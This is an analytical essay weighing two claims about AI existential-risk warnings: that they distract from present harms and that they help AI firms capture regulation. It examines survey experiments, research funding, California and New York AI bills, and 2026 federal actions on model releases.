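In Duran's (2026) podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She thinks billionaires dwell on the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

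A test like Musk's gives nearly every other problem a lower priority. Climate change, wrongful arrests and lost jobs all fail it, since none of them will kill everyone. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. In her version, then, talk of catastrophe mainly distracts regulators and courts, which is why she ties the distraction argument to her charge of regulatory capture.

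Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe. Her evidence is that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. But the executives were also responding to Coxon's resignation, which he did not time to protect data centers. If the warnings had distracted people, the opposition should have weakened afterward. Duran, who sympathizes with Gebru, wrote after the midterm elections in November that voters had dealt Silicon Valley "a crushing blow". That is one partisan's reading of an election about many things, but it suggests the opposition had not weakened.

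In Jacobin, Branko Marcetic grants that rogue agents and superintelligence deserve some worry, but thinks fixation on them is making people forget the harm AI already does. His best example is from the spring of 2026, when an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes were already in the air when officials looked into the report and canceled the operation.

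Marcetic is right that this had nothing to do with superintelligence, but he learned about it from CNN, which published the story on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned and during the argument about extinction. He links to reporting from the same month on AI and students in The New York Times and The Washington Post, so these outlets were evidently still covering present harms. The example also weakens his distinction between present harms and catastrophe, because he notes that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the species.

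### The argument in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, most of them philosophers, collected versions of the argument from the press and rebuilt them in steps. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter.)

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
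   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts people from addressing those harms.

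Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, and add that more investment could support work on both existential risk and present harms.

They agree that executives are prominent in discussions of AI policy. But executives in many other industries are prominent in policy discussions too, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. Executives' money and existing power explain their prominence well enough. Many signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction were academics and others with no company to protect.

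On the third effect, they find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. In February 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, The Washington Post reported on whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about those risks would have little reason to do this. The Google example is less convincing, because a company will fix a present harm that embarrasses it, but critics are more worried about harms that would be expensive to fix, such as the energy its data centers use.

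Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, because thinking about a very large risk leads people to consider many smaller ones that could contribute to it. They concede some tradeoffs. For example, someone worried about bias may want to work on cleaning a model's training data, which could be useless against a machine that escapes control. They still conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

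Most of these replies are good, but this reconstruction makes the argument easier to answer than it needs to be. The first three effects are mostly about who gets rich and who gets heard. A critic could drop all of them and say that people have limited attention, that extinction is more gripping than biased loan software, and that it will therefore draw attention away from the software. This version doesn't assume that anyone is scheming, so the behavior of tobacco executives doesn't answer it, and only measurements can settle it.

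At least one person has managed to take both catastrophe and present harms seriously. Alex Turner works on alignment, the field most closely associated with fears of AI escaping control, and he quit Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a military contract. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his months of effort to keep the company's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and he wanted Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to threaten to resign, but Google signed the contract anyway.

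Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists to warn of extinction, had signed a call for "red lines" that named lethal autonomous weapons as an example. According to Turner, they stayed publicly silent when defending those lines meant opposing the US government. A critic might take their silence as a sign that the movement is distracted from present harms. Turner's explanation is closer to a failure of nerve, and he doesn't suggest that they were too busy thinking about superintelligence.

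### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about catastrophe affect public concern. The two Zurich political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

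Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate dangers, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

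Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized this question might mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

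The headlines about extinction did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | p-value | Corrected p-value |
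|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

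A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines did nothing. The last column corrects for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is well supported. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to think AI could also cause ordinary harm.

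The exception, and the best evidence for the distraction argument, is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. People who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as one would expect if they were comparing those harms with extinction. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. A calculation from that experiment's p-value suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its data. So there may be a small effect of this kind, but probably not a large one.

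The article's title is still stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more accurately that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the press release. According to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

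The experiments also do not quite measure distraction, because participants rated each kind of risk on its own scale and could be very worried about all of them. Someone who rates both bias and extinction at nine out of ten may still write to her senator about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people to rank risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. The control group had also been exposed to talk of extinction, since its members had lived through 2023. And five headlines in an online survey are little exposure compared with a month like September 2026.

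Swoboda and colleagues base their claim that interest in present harms held steady or grew on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. He examined Google searches from January 2022 through the months after the spring of 2023, when the open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all made news. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after these events. Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of growing interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk, while searches about copyright fell.

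The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is surely false, so these numbers are only suggestive. The result for Bender makes sense, though, because a reporter writing about extinction needs someone to call the risk nonsense, and that person can then talk about present harms.

Talk of extinction may also move people too little to draw much attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reviewed a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did the most to make people want to act, and messages about existential risk did the least. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand better governance of AI, and they advise campaigners to talk about concrete harms. They object that talk of extinction leaves people unmoved, which is nearly the opposite of Lennard's complaint.

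That test came before September 2026, when Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, noticed that people who didn't usually talk about AI were asking him whether it would kill everyone. Techdirt once quoted Merchant as saying that doomsaying is just what OpenAI wants. He still thinks AI will not exterminate the human race, but he now thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. If he is right, some people will first become interested in AI because of the risk of extinction, and some of them will go on to care about data centers.

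The evidence on public concern mostly contradicts the distraction argument. Talk of catastrophe could still have a slow effect over years, or a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

### News coverage

People arguing about news coverage rely mostly on impressions. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a March podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how the 2023 talk of an AI apocalypse faded as people began using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties.

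If that impression is accurate, the quiet period offers a rough test of the distraction argument. If the argument is right, stories about present harms should have done well while extinction was out of the news, and by the summer of 2026 opposition to data centers had become a mass movement. But companies had also spent those years building data centers, and people who live beside one hear the noise whether or not the press covers it. That explains the opposition at least as well.

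Even a careful count of articles could mislead, because a scare changes the total amount of coverage as well as how editors divide it. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a week about AI, 80 of them about present harms. After a dramatic resignation they publish 150 a week, 90 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 80 percent to 60 percent, so a critic can say that extinction is crowding out everything else, but there are 10 more articles about present harms each week. The number probably matters more for accountability than the share does, unless the articles about extinction take the front page and the others are placed where few people read them.

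In the autumn of 2026, six weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind over its work for the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with the researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn on humanity. Liguori had joined to work on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently. The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday time. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present society would be "a net evil".

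Liguori's letter very likely reached far fewer people than Coxon's posts, but that difference wouldn't show that the posts drew attention away from it. Google employees have been protesting military contracts since 2018, so Liguori's complaint was less novel, and unlike Coxon, she didn't have colleagues publicly agreeing that their product might kill everyone. A better test would compare coverage of resignations like Liguori's before and after September. Without that comparison, the effect on news coverage is unmeasured, though the share of stories about present harms very likely did fall for a few weeks that month.

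### Research money

The distraction argument looks strongest when applied to funding. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to superintelligence getting an outsized share of resources. Open Philanthropy, they write, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. OpenAI has offered grants for research on the safety of superhuman AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute has launched an alignment fund with backing from other governments, companies and philanthropists. They also looked at job advertisements in August 2025 and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers.

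The evidence is weaker than the argument. The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, and a few weeks of job advertisements are little evidence of a company's budget. More importantly, a large sum for safety research doesn't show that research on present harms lost funding, because that depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy's main donors have also paid for a great deal of work on malaria and farm animals. Without the fear of extinction, much of the $336 million might have gone to those causes instead of to studies of biased software. Loi and colleagues, in defining longtermism, give building a hospital as their example of a present good that it ranks too low.

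Grunewald's analysis includes some grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after that spring's headlines, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase of about two-thirds in annual funding. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

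None of this suggests that work on present harms is losing money to work on extinction risk. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may have been nearly settled before the scare began. The figures are also three years old. Coefficient Giving expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to produce far more philanthropic money, and if they do, many of the people deciding how to spend it will already be worried about superintelligence.

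Loi and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the figures. They write that longtermists multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, and the result outweighs any present harm. Work on the two kinds of harm could in theory inform each other, they say, but not while "one framework is designed to override the other". This fairly describes how some longtermists reason, and a funder who followed that reasoning strictly would give nothing to the Algorithmic Justice League.

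But the argument depends less on future generations than Loi and colleagues suppose. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive outweighs most other problems, so a critic has to challenge the 1 percent itself. Loi and colleagues do, with the familiar objection that such numbers are only personal judgments, but that turns the dispute about distraction into one about probability. Money spent on superintelligence is a distraction if the danger is negligible, but if the danger is 10 percent, as Hubinger thinks, someone could just as fairly complain that concern about biased software distracts people from superintelligence.

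There is good evidence that fear of catastrophe attracts a lot of research money. No one has measured whether that money was diverted from work on present harms, and the little evidence from 2023 suggests it was not.

### Lawmakers' time

By late 2023, existential risk had reached "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about doomsday. That November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered everything else, including elections, human rights and fairness.

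The summit is the clearest case of talk about catastrophe taking up officials' time. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. They may be right, but ministers still spent the day on loss of control rather than discrimination.

US policy gives the critics much less support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but not out of concern about extinction. Later that year Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

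Loi and colleagues describe one way worry about extinction might have reached Congress. In 2022 a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading a series of forums on AI in 2023. The connection deserves scrutiny, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

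Counts of laws and forums measure lawmakers' time imperfectly, because they can't show what hearings a committee would have held if it had worried less about superintelligence. The available evidence from international summits gives some support to the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but the evidence from American legislatures gives very little. California, which has passed more AI laws than most states, has considered bills on both concerns. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, partly because it covered only the largest models and ignored dangers from smaller ones. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and, two weeks after that, one to protect children and other users of companion chatbots.

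## Whether warnings produce the regulation developers want

California's bills on catastrophic risk are also relevant to the accusation that frightened lawmakers pass rules that suit the companies they mean to control. Economists worried about this problem, called regulatory capture, long before the debate about AI. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

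A warning about AI helps developers in this way only if it leads to a rule that leaves them better off than they would be without it. Lobbyists' letters and successive drafts of bills make this easier to check than most claims about who benefits.

### How capture could work

A license is the simplest case. Suppose the government requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, lawyers and auditors before it may release a model. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion a year, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $40 million. The large company might even gain if the cost drives away a competitor that would have taken more than $20 million of its business.

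In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI and have the power to revoke those licenses. His threshold would have exempted a small startup until it built AI good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

A developer can also gain from a rule that addresses future disasters but doesn't affect its current products. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants for years would not meet that definition. Its maker could fully comply with SB 53, and call itself regulated, without changing the program.

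Gebru worries most about promises that take the place of law. Under liability law, people can sue over a faulty product that injures them, so a company's costs rise with the harm it does. Voluntary promises don't stop anyone from suing, but they can lead officials to think they need not enforce existing laws, or lead Congress to protect companies that keep their promises.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

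In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how a sincere campaign can serve somebody else's business. In his example, Baptists want the state to ban Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers profit from it, even if the two groups never meet.

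The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are people who truly believe AI could bring disaster. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and protected them from startups and free, open models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and suspected many paid critics of AI were bootleggers too.

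Yandle's model is useful, but it doesn't put the Baptists on the bootleggers' side. The Baptists would welcome the arrest of every bootlegger in the county, and would be wise to ask for it in the same bill. The bootleggers also benefit only from a law that closes their competitors while they keep selling. Licensing large developers could have that effect, but a ban on superintelligence would not, because no developer would have any to sell.

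Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so opposing regulation suits his business, just as a licensing agency might suit Altman's, though that doesn't make him wrong. If his theory is right, large developers will support bills about catastrophic AI, or at least not fight them very hard.

### The same accusation from opposite directions

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

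Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In it, Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's fears. He called Sacks's attack "perplexing".

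A week later Amodei published a rebuttal in which he stressed how much Anthropic agreed with the administration, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

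Gebru accused the companies of regulatory capture almost a year later, in her interview with Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026. She was criticizing self-regulation. Two days earlier, Trump and several AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards.

Sacks and Gebru use the same phrase, but he wanted fewer rules and she wants the government to enforce the ones it has. Their evidence also conflicts, since a company that has brought a "regulatory frenzy" on itself has not obtained self-regulation. Both could still be right. The big developers would have captured regulation in his sense and in hers if Congress passed a mild national rule that was tedious enough to burden startups and that shielded companies that complied from state laws and lawsuits. What each company has asked for helps show whether either charge is right.

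### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers to guard against mass casualties and comparable disasters from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. OpenAI opposed it, saying it could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, but The Markup (2024) noted that these opponents said very little about its whistleblower protections.

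R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* reports that Chamber of Progress, a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Google, also asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, along with NetChoice and several other organizations. They called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted". In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the groups complained that developers could not reliably calculate one of the figures the bill used and would be "subject to regulatory whim". Google thanked Newsom after he vetoed the bill.

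Opponents also argued that the cost of complying could cripple startups, though few startups spend $100 million training a model. If the opponents were right, the largest companies had a strong reason to support SB 1047, but they opposed it.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, but others in the industry supported it. Musk, who owns xAI, backed the bill, though he called the decision a "tough call". Some employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement in favor of it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

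Anthropic's role is harder to judge. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was heavily involved in softening the bill, and that under the resulting amendments, developers would face punishment only if their models harmed the public. That preference is odd because Anthropic warns of disasters that might leave nobody to sue. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Axios called this cautious support, while Fortune reported that Anthropic had declined to support or oppose the bill.

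### SB 53

The next year Wiener tried again with a much narrower bill, SB 53. It makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but sets no standard the plan must meet. Developers must also report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for a large company from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and let developers withhold from the public their assessments of models used only inside the company.

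A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Anthropic, at the $30 billion annual revenue rate reported in April 2026, takes in that amount in about 17 minutes.

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed even this version. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These three groups objected to the revenue threshold because small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. That is a reasonable point about risk, and the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto also made it. But the groups' request would also have extended the burden to smaller competitors. A theorist of capture would expect bootleggers to ask for that, but here the request came from groups fighting the bill.

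Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Wiener's office similarly described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic was therefore endorsing a bill that would require it to change very little, and other companies' lobbyists had already reduced the bill's requirements.

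The history of SB 53 fits badly with Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it near the end of the process. Anthropic also praised the bill's exemption for small companies, which Sacks left out of his argument. There is some support for a milder suspicion, that Anthropic benefits from the law because it already pays for safety work and its rivals would now have to pay as well. Anthropic wrote that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on their safety work and disclosures, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field".

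OpenAI instead proposed, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that California treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it planned to sign that code. OpenAI (2025) warned publicly of a "patchwork of state rules" and compared it to hampering California's aerospace industry during the space race. The proposal is much closer to what Gebru describes, a company asking the state to accept promises it has made elsewhere.

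### New York and Congress

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That month Clark complained that a developer could face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

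The companies divided more sharply over whether states should regulate AI. In the spring of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

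Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December. The order directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a single national framework that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought weaker terms, then said benefits likely exceeded costs | Endorsed the narrowed bill | Criticized the fines, then welcomed the softened act | Opposed |
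| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal and European commitments instead | Welcomed the softened act | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | No prominent position of its own | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through an industry alliance | Lobbied for it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position |

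Andreessen's prediction fits these cases poorly. Google and Meta fought these bills, even though they can afford compliance better than almost anyone. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for a licensing agency, but the company fought the first bill that would have bound it.

AI companies did, in a sense, capture the California and New York laws, which are both far weaker than the bills that began the process. But they did so by opposing regulation and complaining about its costs, an ordinary method that works just as well for sugar producers and banks. People who warned of catastrophe got the bills introduced, and lobbyists who mostly did not talk about catastrophe weakened them. It would be strange to blame the weakness of SB 53 on the advocates who had wanted independent audits.

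### What companies say in public and what they ask for

Developers' speeches are a poor guide to their lobbying. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had argued that general-purpose models like its own should not automatically count as high risk. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring the government's approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous".

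Calling for federal rules can also be a way of avoiding state ones. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener in 2024 that Washington should handle the matter. Congress had still passed no AI safety law by August 2026. When a state bill is about to pass and nobody has written a federal one, a company that asks for a federal law instead is in practice asking for no law. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but in endorsing SB 53 it wrote that powerful AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

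OpenAI then changed its position, and on 22 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their models during training and testing, not only after release. According to Goryachev, the company gave the Hugging Face break-in as its reason and as evidence that voluntary self-policing was not enough. Forkast reports that Lehane called the new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that OpenAI would support state laws in the hope that they become the national standard, while also asking Congress for mandatory rules.

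Within a week OpenAI also backed a bill about an existing product. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), it told Newsom that it "strongly supports" protections for children who use companion chatbots. This counts against the idea that developers will accept only rules about distant disasters. It is not very strong evidence, though, because OpenAI said the bill builds on measures it had already adopted.

### A license in all but name

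So far the laws had placed little burden on developers. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that had warned most insistently, faced much harsher treatment.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. If that is right, a developer's warning led fairly directly to a federal policy. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Legal analysts at Just Security point out that Trump would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order named none.

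Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same technology with more safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later, it received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The directive relied on export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

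The government feared that someone could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, noted reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It said that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

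The order lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and by 1 July both models were available again. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these steps together amount to a licensing system, and repeated the claim in Lawfare that October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about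 the framework. Conner is a critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the industry, had already called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

### Whether the license helped Anthropic

The standoff clearly hurt Anthropic at first. The company lost its best products within days of launching one of them, and had to apologize to customers. It had filed to go public less than two weeks earlier. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors now had to consider the risk that the government could turn off the company's models at will. That risk probably hurt Anthropic more than the lost sales, because its other models stayed available throughout.

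According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had also just called for an option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It wanted companies to slow down together, but it paused alone for two weeks. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a pause by one company mostly helps less careful competitors.

The warning may not have been the only cause. Earlier in the year, the dispute over military use had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An administration that already disliked Anthropic may have acted on a safety concern it would have ignored at a friendlier company. But the restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that dislike alone doesn't explain the decision.

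The settlement looks more like capture than the order does. Anthropic promised to show the government its most advanced models before release and to create research teams to work on the government's priorities. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring how serious a jailbreak is, which it hoped would become the basis of "systematic rules for the whole industry". If the government adopts that system, four of the industry's largest companies will have helped write a standard that all the others must meet.

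That is a real danger, and secrecy makes it worse, because companies with good connections in Washington can learn what officials want while others have to guess. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. But the framework applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so trailing companies can release theirs without asking. Until they catch up, the framework slows the leaders down, which is the reverse of an ordinary barrier to entry.

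Few people in the industry acted as if they had gotten the regulation they wanted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach now wished for the kind of regulation they had under Biden. Anthropic's warnings helped bring about federal control of AI releases, and Anthropic was the first to suffer from it. Whether Anthropic eventually benefits depends on rules that only people in the government and a few companies have seen.

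### The September accord

The voluntary standards that prompted Gebru's interview are a better example for her argument. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports.

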